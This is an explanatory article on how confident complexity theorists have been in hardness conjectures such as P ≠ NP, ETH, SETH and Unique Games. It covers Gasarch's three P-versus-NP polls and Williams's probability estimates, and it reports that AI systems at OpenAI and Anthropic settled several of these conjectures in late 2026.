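# How confident complexity theorists are in hardness conjectures, and how well calibrated they have been

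## What is a hardness conjecture, and which ones matter here?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem. Much of it rests on hardness conjectures, which are unproven claims that every algorithm for some problem needs at least a stated amount of time or another resource. The best known is P ≠ NP, which dates from the early 1970s and carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Researchers have used others as working assumptions for decades, mostly to explain why nobody could find a faster algorithm for some task. In October and November 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic settled many of these conjectures. Some turned out true and some false, so it is now possible to compare what experts believed with what was true.

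### Running time, P and NP

Theorists judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the input size $n$, measured on the slowest input of each size (the worst case). $O(n^2)$ means "at most some constant times $n^2$ once $n$ is large", and $\Omega(n^2)$ means "at least some constant times $n^2$ once $n$ is large".

The main dividing line is between polynomial time, where the number of steps stays below some fixed power of $n$, and exponential time, such as $2^n$. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. For the same $n$, $2^n$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ steps, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

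P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems where every yes answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one per pair, but Fortnow notes that nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether everything in NP is also in P, which would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly.

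The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. An input is a logical formula such as

$$(x \lor y \lor z)\land(\lnot x \lor y \lor z)\land(x \lor \lnot y \lor z)\land(\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor \lnot z)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Each bracket is a clause with at most three literals (a literal is a variable or its negation), and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Here, setting all three variables to false breaks the first clause. Making only $x$ true breaks the second, and making only $y$ true breaks the third. With $x$ and $y$ true and $z$ false, all four clauses hold, so the answer is yes.

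Each of these clauses rules out exactly one of the eight possible assignments. Four more clauses could rule out the other four, and then no assignment would satisfy them all. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments, and every clause on three different variables rules out an eighth of them. The ruled-out sets overlap in complicated ways, and 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment remains.

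3-SAT is special because every problem in NP reduces to it. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns any input of A into an input of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, and a short further step reduces satisfiability to 3-SAT. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Theorists have since found tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, by Fortnow's count. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would put all of NP in P.

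### The conjectures

P ≠ NP is the claim that no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT, or any other NP-complete problem. It is still open.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the stronger claim that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is now the number of variables. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) traces it to a 1999 paper by Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, the same problem with up to $k$ literals per clause. It is the claim that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some $k$ for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$. Under SETH, as clauses get longer, no algorithm would do much better than trying every assignment. OpenAI refuted both hypotheses in October 2026 with a faster algorithm for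 k-SAT, and Anthropic released its own in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

Two more conjectures concern problems known to be in P, where the open question is how small the exponent in the running time can be. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of $n$ numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9 does, since −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. A simple method sorts the list, then fixes each number in turn and moves two pointers inward from the ends to look for the other two. That takes about $n$ steps for each fixed number, so about $n^2$ in all. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points of a network. The textbook method checks every possible stopover between every pair of points, which makes about $n^3$ combinations in a network of $n$ points.

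*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) states the hypotheses that, for integers of polynomial size, 3SUM needs time $n^{2-o(1)}$ and APSP needs time $n^{3-o(1)}$. The $o(1)$ term shrinks to zero, so the hypotheses allow small savings but no lower exponent. The paper refutes both with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

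Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns systems of equations in which each equation has two variables and the value of either one determines the other, such as $x - y = 3$ modulo 7. If some assignment satisfies every equation, it is easy to find by guessing a value for one variable and following the equations to the others. If this leads to a contradiction, another value can be tried, and modulo 7 this takes at most seven guesses for each connected part of the system. This method can fail when even a few equations can't be satisfied. The conjecture is that for all small positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if the variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the equations from those where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $\delta$.

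OpenAI proved this in October 2026, and Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists the result as a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to such systems. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture also makes it NP-hard, for many optimization problems, to find an approximation even slightly better than the one given by semidefinite programming, a standard technique. The theorem rules out fast algorithms for these tasks only if P ≠ NP. OpenAI had to find a reduction, which is itself an algorithm, and the proof contains no unconditional lower bound on any algorithm's running time.

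VP ≠ VNP is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. For a two-by-two matrix with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For an $n$-by-$n$ matrix, both are sums of $n!$ products and differ only in the minus signs. Those signs allow Gaussian elimination to compute the determinant in about $n^3$ steps, but nobody has found a comparably fast method for the permanent. Fortnow gives the definitions in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, and can reuse intermediate results freely. VP contains the families of polynomials, with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, that circuits of polynomial size can compute. VNP contains the families obtained by summing a VP polynomial over all 0/1 settings of some extra variables. The permanent is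 complete for VNP over the ordinary numbers, so VP ≠ VNP means that no polynomial-size algebraic circuit computes it. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved this in November 2026. Fortnow cautions that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary computers, so P versus NP remains open.

The remaining two conjectures are about easiness. L is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size, which is enough to store a fixed number of pointers into the input and little else. RL and BPL are the corresponding classes for algorithms that can also toss coins. An RL algorithm may err only when the right answer is yes, while a BPL algorithm may err, with limited probability, on either answer. The conjecture L = RL = BPL is that coin tosses do not let algorithms with this little memory solve any more problems. OpenAI proved it in October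 2026.

The other concerns the matrix multiplication exponent, ω. It is the smallest number such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some method multiplies two $n$-by-$n$ matrices in $O(n^{\omega+\varepsilon})$ arithmetic operations. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and it cannot go below 2, because the answer alone has $n^2$ entries. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes the long-standing conjecture that ω = 2, meaning that multiplying matrices is almost as fast as writing down their entries. Gasarch recounts the most recent results in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The best upper bound was just above 2.371 in August 2026. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October and proved in November that no arithmetic circuit does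 better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

### From SETH down to P ≠ NP

SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP. To see the second implication, suppose P = NP. A 3-SAT formula on $n$ variables has $O(n^3)$ different clauses, so some algorithm would solve 3-SAT in time polynomial in $n$. Every polynomial is eventually smaller than $2^{cn}$ for any constant $c > 0$, so ETH would be false.

For the other step, suppose ETH fails, so that for every $c > 0$ some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{cn}$. A clause with four literals, $(p \lor q \lor r \lor s)$, splits into $(p \lor q \lor u)\land(\lnot u \lor r \lor s)$ with one new variable $u$. A clause with $k$ literals splits the same way, with $k-3$ new variables. A k-SAT formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses therefore becomes a 3-SAT formula with at most $n + (k-3)m$ variables. If $m$ is at most a constant times $n$, the number of variables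 grows only by a constant factor, and choosing a small enough $c$ offsets that growth.

Formulas with many more clauses require the sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane. For any small $\delta$, it splits a k-SAT formula into at most $2^{\delta n}$ formulas, each with a number of clauses proportional to $n$. The original is satisfiable if and only if at least one of these formulas is. Solving them one by one still takes far fewer than, say, $2^{n/2}$ steps. This works for every $k$, so SETH fails as well.

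Because SETH implies ETH and ETH implies P ≠ NP, nobody can coherently think ETH more likely than P ≠ NP, or SETH more likely than ETH. Somebody who is 95% sure of P ≠ NP, and thinks ETH 80% likely if P ≠ NP holds, should put ETH at 76%. Experts have described their confidence in these stronger claims differently. In a text from about 2024, published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch called ETH widely believed. The Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, an undated talk abstract, reports "no consensus" on ETH, SETH or Unique Games. Its speaker had worked on ETH and SETH with Paturi.

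Refuting one conjecture in the chain also refutes every stronger one, but not the weaker ones. The refutation of ETH therefore refuted SETH too, but left P ≠ NP open. Up to a polynomial factor, OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm takes time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. For large $n$, this is less than $2^{cn}$ for every fixed $c > 0$, but far more than any polynomial. The algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because the reduction to 3-SAT creates too many variables.

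The 3SUM and APSP conjectures are not part of the chain, because P ≠ NP does not determine the exponent of a problem inside P. They also had weaker support. Gasarch counted some 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM, but regretted that no analogue of the Cook–Levin theorem tied 3SUM to a whole natural class, as that theorem ties 3-SAT to NP.

### Why the field works with conjectures

A single efficient algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy, but a proof that it is hard must rule out every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Fortnow illustrates this with neural networks. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that no setting of the weights solves a problem like the Facebook one, and also rule out infinitely many other efficient algorithms.

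Theorists call a proof of this kind a lower bound, and they have few strong ones. For Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, a lower bound above every polynomial for some NP problem would prove P ≠ NP. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that earlier bounds for problems like element distinctness (deciding whether all items in a list are different) were only linear in the input size. The first such bound above linear appeared in OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper in November 2026, and it is only $n$ times a power of $\log n$. OpenAI's formal proof covers a related kind of network, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) formally proves that the bound extends to Boolean circuits.

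Progress on the algebraic side looked similar until VP ≠ VNP fell. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a lower bound of order $n^4/\log n$ on the size of arithmetic formulas for the permanent. An $n$-by-$n$ matrix has $n^2$ entries, so this bound is less than the square of the input size.

Complexity theorists have also proved theorems about why the proofs are so hard to find. In *My 116-page survey article on P vs. NP*, a post introducing his 2017 survey, Aaronson names three barriers: relativization, natural proofs and algebrization. Each rules out a family of proof techniques.

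A proof relativizes if it stays valid when every algorithm in it gains access to the same oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers some fixed type of question in a single step. Diagonalization, the classic way to separate complexity classes, constructs a problem that each algorithm of a given kind gets wrong at least once, and such proofs usually relativize. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay built one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different, so no relativizing proof can settle whether P equals NP. Some proofs don't relativize, including a famous proof that IP equals PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose yes-answers an all-powerful prover can demonstrate to a fast, coin-tossing questioner, and PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, describes a new oracle that lets quantum computers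 solve a problem outside IP, although IP contains everything they can do in polynomial time without oracles.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich discovered the natural proofs barrier in the 1990s. Most proofs of circuit lower bounds identify a property that no function with small circuits has, then show that the supposedly hard function has it. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if a fair share of all functions have the property and a fast algorithm can recognize it from a function's full table of values. The property then gives a fast test for distinguishing random functions from functions with small circuits. But cryptographers believe that pseudorandom functions exist, which have small circuits and which no fast test can distinguish from random ones. If this hardness conjecture is true, natural proofs cannot show that an NP problem needs circuits larger than every polynomial.

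Algebrization is a barrier to some of the proof techniques that get around relativization. The proof that IP = PSPACE replaces logical formulas with polynomials, which agree with the formulas on 0 and 1 but also take values at other numbers. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the oracle idea to cover such proofs by also giving algorithms access to a polynomial version of the oracle. The known proofs of this type still hold with these extended oracles. But P equals NP with some extended oracles and differs from NP with others, so polynomials used in this way are not enough to settle P versus NP.

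### Worst cases, real sizes and claims of easiness

All the time-based conjectures above concern worst cases. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method for 3-SAT fails on some formulas, but Fortnow points out that solvers could still work well on the problems people care about. Cryptography needs a stronger assumption, that some problems are hard for almost every randomly chosen key, and nobody has derived this from P ≠ NP.

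An algorithm with a better growth rate isn't necessarily faster on inputs of realistic size. The new 3SUM algorithm improves on $n^2$ by a factor of $n^{0.0008}$. Even ignoring the constants, that factor reaches 2 only when the list has $2^{1250}$ numbers, or about $10^{376}$, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Theorists call an algorithm galactic if it is faster only on inputs too large ever to occur. The algorithm that refuted ETH is also galactic. Even with its hidden constant set to 1, it would take about $2^{0.66n}$ steps on a formula with $n = 2^{100}$ variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicted that it will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical SAT solvers. Likewise, even if P = NP, the algorithm that proves it might be too slow for anyone to use.

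Conjectures also differ in whether they claim hardness or easiness. ETH, SETH and the 3SUM and APSP conjectures claim hardness, so a fast enough algorithm would refute any of them. The conjecture that ω = 2 claims easiness, so a proof that ω > 2 would refute it and show that the experts who believed it had been too optimistic about algorithms. A plain count of refuted conjectures would mix these two kinds of error.

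Every settled conjecture in the table below has a proof or disproof in Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a proof. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) that the Lean proof for L = RL = BPL came after the original paper.

| Conjecture | Claim | Direction | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT | Hardness | Open |
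| ETH | 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$ | Hardness | Refuted, October 2026 |
| SETH | k-SAT needs close to $2^n$ as $k$ grows | Hardness | Refuted, October 2026 |
| 3SUM | Three numbers summing to zero: about $n^2$ | Hardness | Refuted, October 2026 |
| APSP | All-pairs shortest paths: about $n^3$ | Hardness | Refuted, October 2026 |
| Unique Games | Nearly and barely satisfiable systems are NP-hard to tell apart | Hardness, if P ≠ NP | Proved, October 2026 |
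| VP ≠ VNP | No polynomial-size algebraic circuits for the permanent | Hardness | Proved, November 2026 |
| L = RL = BPL | Coin tosses add nothing when memory is logarithmic | Easiness | Proved, October 2026 |
| ω = 2 | Matrix multiplication in about $n^2$ operations | Easiness | Refuted, November 2026 (ω = 9/4) |

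## What have polls of researchers found about P versus NP?

William Gasarch has polled researchers about P versus NP three times, and each time about nine in ten of those who took a side chose P ≠ NP. Because of these polls, there is more evidence about what researchers think of P versus NP than about any other conjecture in the table. Gasarch is a complexity theorist at the University of Maryland who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow. SIGACT News, a newsletter for theoretical computer scientists, published the results in 2002, 2012 and 2019. Gasarch names the polls by those years, although people answered each one the year before.

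### How Gasarch ran the polls

Gasarch conducted the survey in *The P=?NP Poll* (2002) fairly casually, by posting to theory newsgroups and emailing theorists whose addresses he happened to have. Exactly 100 people replied, and he thought nearly all of them had opinions worth taking seriously. They told him when they expected the problem to be resolved, which way it would go, and what techniques would be needed.

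For the 2012 poll, Gasarch used email again and added an appeal on the blog. The main question was "Do you think P=NP or not?", with a note that other answers were welcome (Gasarch, 2011, *I am conducting a NEW POLL on P vs NP*). He then asked "When do you think it will be resolved?" and included a question about techniques. People from outside computer science could take part. He asked more than 200 theorists, and 152 people responded.

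The 2019 poll, run on SurveyMonkey, drew 124 responses. Most of its 19 questions were yes/no, and the main one was now "Do you think P = NP?". In *P vs NP and Related Questions*, Gasarch told readers of SIGACT News that gut answers were fine. He repeated the invitation on the blog in *Soliciting answers for THIRD survey about P vs NP* (Gasarch, 2018), with a deadline of 1 October 2018.

### The split

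Gasarch (2019), in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, compares the results of all three polls. "Independent" means that the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute P = NP.

| Poll | Responses | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Independent | No opinion or other | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 (9%) | 4 (4%) | 26 (26%) | 61 of 70 (87%) |
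| 2012 | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 (8%) | 5 (3%) | 8 (5%) | 126 of 138 (91%) |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 (12%) | 0 | 0 | 109 of 124 (88%) |

(The published counts for 2012 add up to 151, so one response is missing.)

Gasarch's reported shares for P ≠ NP (61%, 83% and 88%) are percentages of all respondents, including those who gave no opinion. In 2002, 22 people gave no opinion. Among people who chose a side, the share for P ≠ NP was almost the same in 2002 as in 2019, so the apparent rise in confidence comes mostly from fewer people declining to choose.

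It is unclear why that number fell. Gasarch wondered whether the field had matured, or whether the web form made people feel they had to tick a box. The form may explain why nobody abstained in 2019, but it can't explain the earlier drop, from 22 people without an opinion in 2002 to two who said they didn't know in 2012, because people wrote their answers freely in both of those polls.

Gasarch described most of the nine respondents who chose P = NP in 2002 as respectable members of the community, though a few said they had chosen it just to be contrary. Moshe Vardi, a logician who had bet on P = NP at nontrivial odds, called it "a protest vote" against overconfidence.

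### Where the 80% and the 99% come from

Gasarch's (2019) blog post about the 2019 poll, *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now!*, puts belief in P ≠ NP "at about 80%", which is lower than the article's figure. Among people who had thought about the problem a lot, it puts belief at 99%.

The right figure for the main question in 2019 is 88%. The article's only 80% result for P ≠ NP comes from a different question, meant only for people who had already answered P ≠ NP. They had to imagine that three theorists they trust announce that P versus NP has been resolved, but leave without saying which way. Of the 89 people who answered, 72 still guessed P ≠ NP (81%, printed in the article as 80%) and 17 switched to P = NP. The blog's figure probably comes from this question, though Gasarch doesn't say so. It could also be a rough average of all three polls, which together give 296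 of 376, or 79%.

Gasarch designed the 3 a.m. question to compare two beliefs, that P ≠ NP and that nobody is close to proving it. If P = NP, somebody might stumble on the algorithm tomorrow. If P ≠ NP, most theorists expect a proof to take a long time, so news of a sudden resolution is some evidence for P = NP. Somebody who is 95% sure of P ≠ NP (odds of 19 to 1) should switch to P = NP if a resolution by now would be more than 19 times as likely under P = NP as under P ≠ NP.

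Gasarch would switch, and had already said so in *My response to the Gasarch P vs NP poll* (Computational Complexity, 2011). He was surprised that so few others would. This may be because the three visitors he named, Alexander Razborov, Avi Wigderson and Andrew Yao, all think P ≠ NP, a flaw that several respondents pointed out. Fortnow said that three specialists in algorithms at the door "might be a different story".

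In the article, Gasarch separates "the experts", people known to have thought seriously about the problem, from "the masses". The experts split 99% to 1% in favour of P ≠ NP, and the masses split 87% to 13%. The 99% depends on Gasarch's judgement of who is an expert, and he does not list or count the experts.

Those percentages don't fit the totals. For one dissenter to round to 1%, there must be at least 67 experts. That leaves at most 57 other people to cast 14 of the 15 votes for P = NP, so at least about 25% of the non-experts would have chosen it, not 13%. The 13% fits if there were about nine experts and all of them chose P ≠ NP, but then the experts' figure should be 100%. The 99% is better read as nearly everyone Gasarch considers an expert than as a measured share. Even so, a bracketed remark in the same article lists Vardi, Donald Knuth, Richard Lipton and Emanuele Viola as "serious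 people who think P=NP".

### When did they expect an answer?

The timing answers are the part of the polls that events can already test. The table groups the published counts into longer periods.

| Expected resolution | 2002 poll | 2012 poll | 2019 poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020–2029 | 13 | 17 | 26 |
| 2030–2059 | 27 | 33 | 43 |
| 2060–2099 | 5 | 28 | 12 |
| 2100 or later | 12 | 15 | 33 |
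| "Long time" | – | 22 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Don't know or no answer | 21 | 8 | 0 |

The 2002 column adds up to 100. The others have unexplained errors. The 2012 counts add up to only 130 of 152 responses, and the 2019 counts add up to 132, more than the number of people who responded. Gasarch made a smaller error in 2002, writing that 57 people expected a resolution before 2070. His own counts give 57 before 2060 and 61 before 2070.

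P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity. Of the 79 people who said in 2002 when they expected it to be resolved, 17 (22%) wrongly expected a resolution before 2020. Another eight, whose comments Gasarch printed with their names, gave a year between 2020 and 2025, including Béla Bollobás and Doron Zeilberger (both 2020) and Michael Sipser (around 2025). At least 25 of the 79 (32%) have therefore been wrong.

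As a graduate student in the 1970s, Sipser had bet Len Adleman an ounce of gold that somebody would solve P versus NP by the end of the century, and he lost. Stephen Fenner, who expected the problem never to be resolved, offered to bet $5,000 that it would stay open for another five years, $1,000 for ten years, $500 for twenty and $200 for forty. He would have won the first three bets.

Predictions in the later polls have had less time to be tested. Both people who in 2012 expected a resolution before 2020 were wrong. In *Polls And Predictions And P=NP* (Dick and Ken, 2011), a post written with Kenneth Regan, Lipton had predicted a resolution on 12 December 2012. The 17 people in 2012 and 26 in 2019 who chose the 2020s will be right if the problem is resolved by the end of 2029.

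The 2002 answers don't look bad so far as a group forecast. If the spread of dates represents the group's uncertainty, the group gave a 22% chance of a resolution before 2020, and none came. The way the forecast moved looks worse. The median answer fell in the 2030s in the 2002 poll and in the 2050s in the 2019 poll, roughly 30 to 40 years away each time. Peter Shor, who chose the 2050s in 2019, explained that nobody can see more than 30 years ahead, so the date only meant "not before then". Fortnow said he would always answer 50 years. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, doubted that anyone can give decent probabilities for an event that depends on knowledge nobody has yet.

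Timing guesses about other problems have failed in the opposite direction. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, lists his own for the Unique Games Conjecture. In 2006 he wrongly expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he correctly expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI released a proof that October. In 2019 he wrote that L = RL seemed harder to prove than it had ten years earlier, and added "Maybe it's not true!" OpenAI also proved L = RL in October 2026.

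Respondents to the 2019 poll also named the other open problem they most wanted to see solved. One answer was the Erdős–Turán conjecture, which says that if the reciprocals of a set of positive integers add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, recalls thinking that people might prove it for sequences of four numbers but that anything longer was out of reach. OpenAI proved it for every length. Another answer, with four votes, was the Riemann hypothesis. Hal Gabow had predicted that P versus NP would be resolved by 2029 because so many smart people were working on it, and Gasarch asked whether the same reasoning meant that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved soon. The Riemann hypothesis has since been resolved. P versus NP is still open, and Fortnow wrote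 that none of OpenAI's October results brought it any closer to resolution.

### What techniques did they expect?

Gasarch also asked what techniques would resolve P versus NP. In 2002, 52 people answered. Sixteen expected new techniques, 11 combinatorics or complexity theory, 10 some branch of mathematics that theorists don't usually study, and 9 logic. Gasarch counted 36 who thought the right technique already existed but nobody yet knew how to apply it, more than he had expected. In 2012, 63 of the 71 people who guessed expected new or hard mathematics, compared with about 40 of 93 in 2019. He sorted free-text answers into categories by hand, so the drop may not mean much.

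The most popular specific programme was geometric complexity theory, which tries to prove lower bounds using algebraic geometry. Eleven people named it in 2012, and Gasarch thought eight were alluding to it in 2019.

A few people expected a computer to find the proof. Zeilberger predicted in 2002 that the proof would use ideas that only computers could find and analyse. In 2019 Oliver Friedman expected a neural network to discover a proof that people could check line by line without an intuition for why it was true. Gasarch doubted that a computer would solve the problem. Nobody can test these predictions on P versus NP yet, but Friedman's description resembles what Gasarch wrote about OpenAI's papers on other problems, most of which even experts found hard to read.

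### Factoring, graph isomorphism and randomness

The 2012 poll invited comments on other problems, but only a few people gave any. The 2019 poll had a yes/no question on each. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Factoring is the problem of finding a number's prime factors. BPP is the class of yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with coin tosses and a small chance of error, so P = BPP means that all of these problems can also be solved in polynomial time without coin tosses.

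| Question | 2012, yes | 2019, yes | 2019, no | 2019 "experts", yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is graph isomorphism in P? | 14 of 21 | 52 (48%) | 56 (52%) | 70% |
| Is factoring in P? | 8 of 21 | 38 (35%) | 70 (65%) | 31% |
| Does P = BPP? | 13 of 13 | 61 (65%) | 33 (35%) | 98% |

Opinion was far more divided on these problems than on P versus NP, and Gasarch noted that neither experts nor the masses were confident about graph isomorphism or factoring. Between the two polls, László Babai found an algorithm for graph isomorphism that is only slightly slower than polynomial, yet the share of respondents who thought the problem was in P fell. Gasarch saw that the result could be taken as a step towards showing the problem is in P, or as the limit of current techniques and so a sign that it is not.

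The results on P = BPP suggest that the makeup of the sample matters. Everybody who commented on it in 2012 believed it, but a third of respondents rejected it in 2019. Gasarch knew of no new evidence against it and suspected that more non-experts had answered, or that slow progress on removing randomness from algorithms had made people doubtful. None of the polls had a question on whether the Unique Games Conjecture is true. It came up in 2019 only because two people named it as the problem they most wanted solved.

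### What the polls can and can't show

People chose whether to take part, and each poll reached a different group. The 2019 poll was an open web link, so there is no way to know how many theorists saw it and ignored it. Of the 94 respondents who gave their highest degree, 61 had a PhD. Five respondents predicted that Harambe, a zoo gorilla who had become an internet joke, would resolve P versus NP, more than named any human.

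Some respondents gave contradictory answers. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, and if P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses to P. In 2019, ten of the people who thought P = NP also answered a question on whether the hierarchy collapses, and two of them said it does not. Gasarch thought they were confused. Only 15 people voted for P = NP, so a few careless answers could noticeably change the size of the minority.

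A bigger limitation is that a yes/no answer doesn't show how sure somebody is. In 2011, a reader commenting on Gasarch's announcement pointed this out and suggested asking for probabilities, because the existing question only shows whether a person's probability is above one half. If every theorist were 60% sure that P ≠ NP, a poll would find 100% support for it, just as it would if they were all 99.9% sure. The 88% is therefore a share of respondents and shouldn't be read as an 88% chance that P ≠ NP. The same 109 voters include Fortnow, who compared believers in P = NP to people who think Elvis is alive, and Dmytro Taranovsky, who agreed with the consensus but saw "substantial uncertainty".

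The effect of social pressure is harder to assess, because nobody has compared named with fully anonymous answers. Fortnow's comparison probably discouraged people from defending P = NP in public, although the pollster calls that view respectable in *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2019). Of the 93 people who said in 2019 whether Gasarch could print their responses, 39 allowed it with their names, 47 allowed it without their names, and 7 refused. Gasarch still knew who had written at least one of the anonymous comments. Pressure could also push some people toward answering P = NP, as the contrarians of 2002 suggest.

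Physicists have had similar problems with opinion polls. In *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*, Norsen and Nelson (2013) gave an existing survey to people at a second conference. They found it hard to draw scientific conclusions from the results, but thought the results revealed something about the culture of the field. Gasarch makes a similarly modest claim for his polls, that they are an objective record of subjective opinion. His polls are good evidence that most theorists who take a side have favoured P ≠ NP since at least 2001, but weak evidence of how strongly they favour it. They also can't show whether opinion changed much from one poll to the next.

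There seems to have been no fourth poll, either before or after October 2026. Gasarch wrote in 2019 that he might run another if the problem was still open in ten years. Since the autumn, only individuals have stated their views. Fortnow, for example, wrote in Computational Complexity that his belief in P ≠ NP has not wavered.

The polls also included no questions about ETH and SETH, the two hypotheses about satisfiability that OpenAI refuted in October 2026. In a comment on the 2019 poll, Paul Beame wrote that a lot now depended on SETH, that it seemed plausible for P ≠ NP to be true and SETH false, and that somebody should ask people about both hypotheses. Gasarch promised to do so in the next poll if someone reminded him, but both were refuted before another poll took place.

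## What odds did individual theorists give before autumn 2026?

Gasarch's polls recorded which side people took on P versus NP, but not how sure they were. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, put numbers on his own beliefs in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, an article already in circulation by February 2018. He warned that the values were not rigorous and that the order of the conjectures mattered more than the exact figures. These are four of his estimates:

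| Statement | Williams's probability |
|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 80% |
| NEXP = coNEXP | 80% |
| TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | 50% |
| NEXP ≠ EXP | 45% |

### Why only 80%?

Williams explained his reasoning to the podcaster Ryan Peterman in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, an undated interview from before the refutation of SETH. He recalled that he first put the probability of P ≠ NP at about 75%, then raised it to 80% after Aaronson, a college classmate, objected. Given that change, his estimate is evidently uncertain by at least five points.

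Williams's main reason was that new algorithms surprise researchers all the time, while new lower bounds usually confirm what everybody already expected. He had often had to revise his own sense of what algorithms could do, and he concluded that theorists understand polynomial-time computation less well than they think.

Williams was even more willing to believe in fast algorithms when the time limit is exponential, and he put the chance that EXP and NEXP differ at 45%. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and NEXP is the class of problems for which evidence of a yes answer can be checked in exponential time. Williams described NEXP versus EXP as P versus NP for extremely compressed inputs. For example, a tiny program might print any requested part of an enormous satisfiability formula. The question is whether an algorithm given only the program can decide whether the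 formula is satisfiable, in time polynomial in the formula's full length. A formula with such a short description must be very regular. Practical SAT solvers do well on formulas from hardware design, which are also regular, so Williams thought regularity might make satisfiability easy in general.

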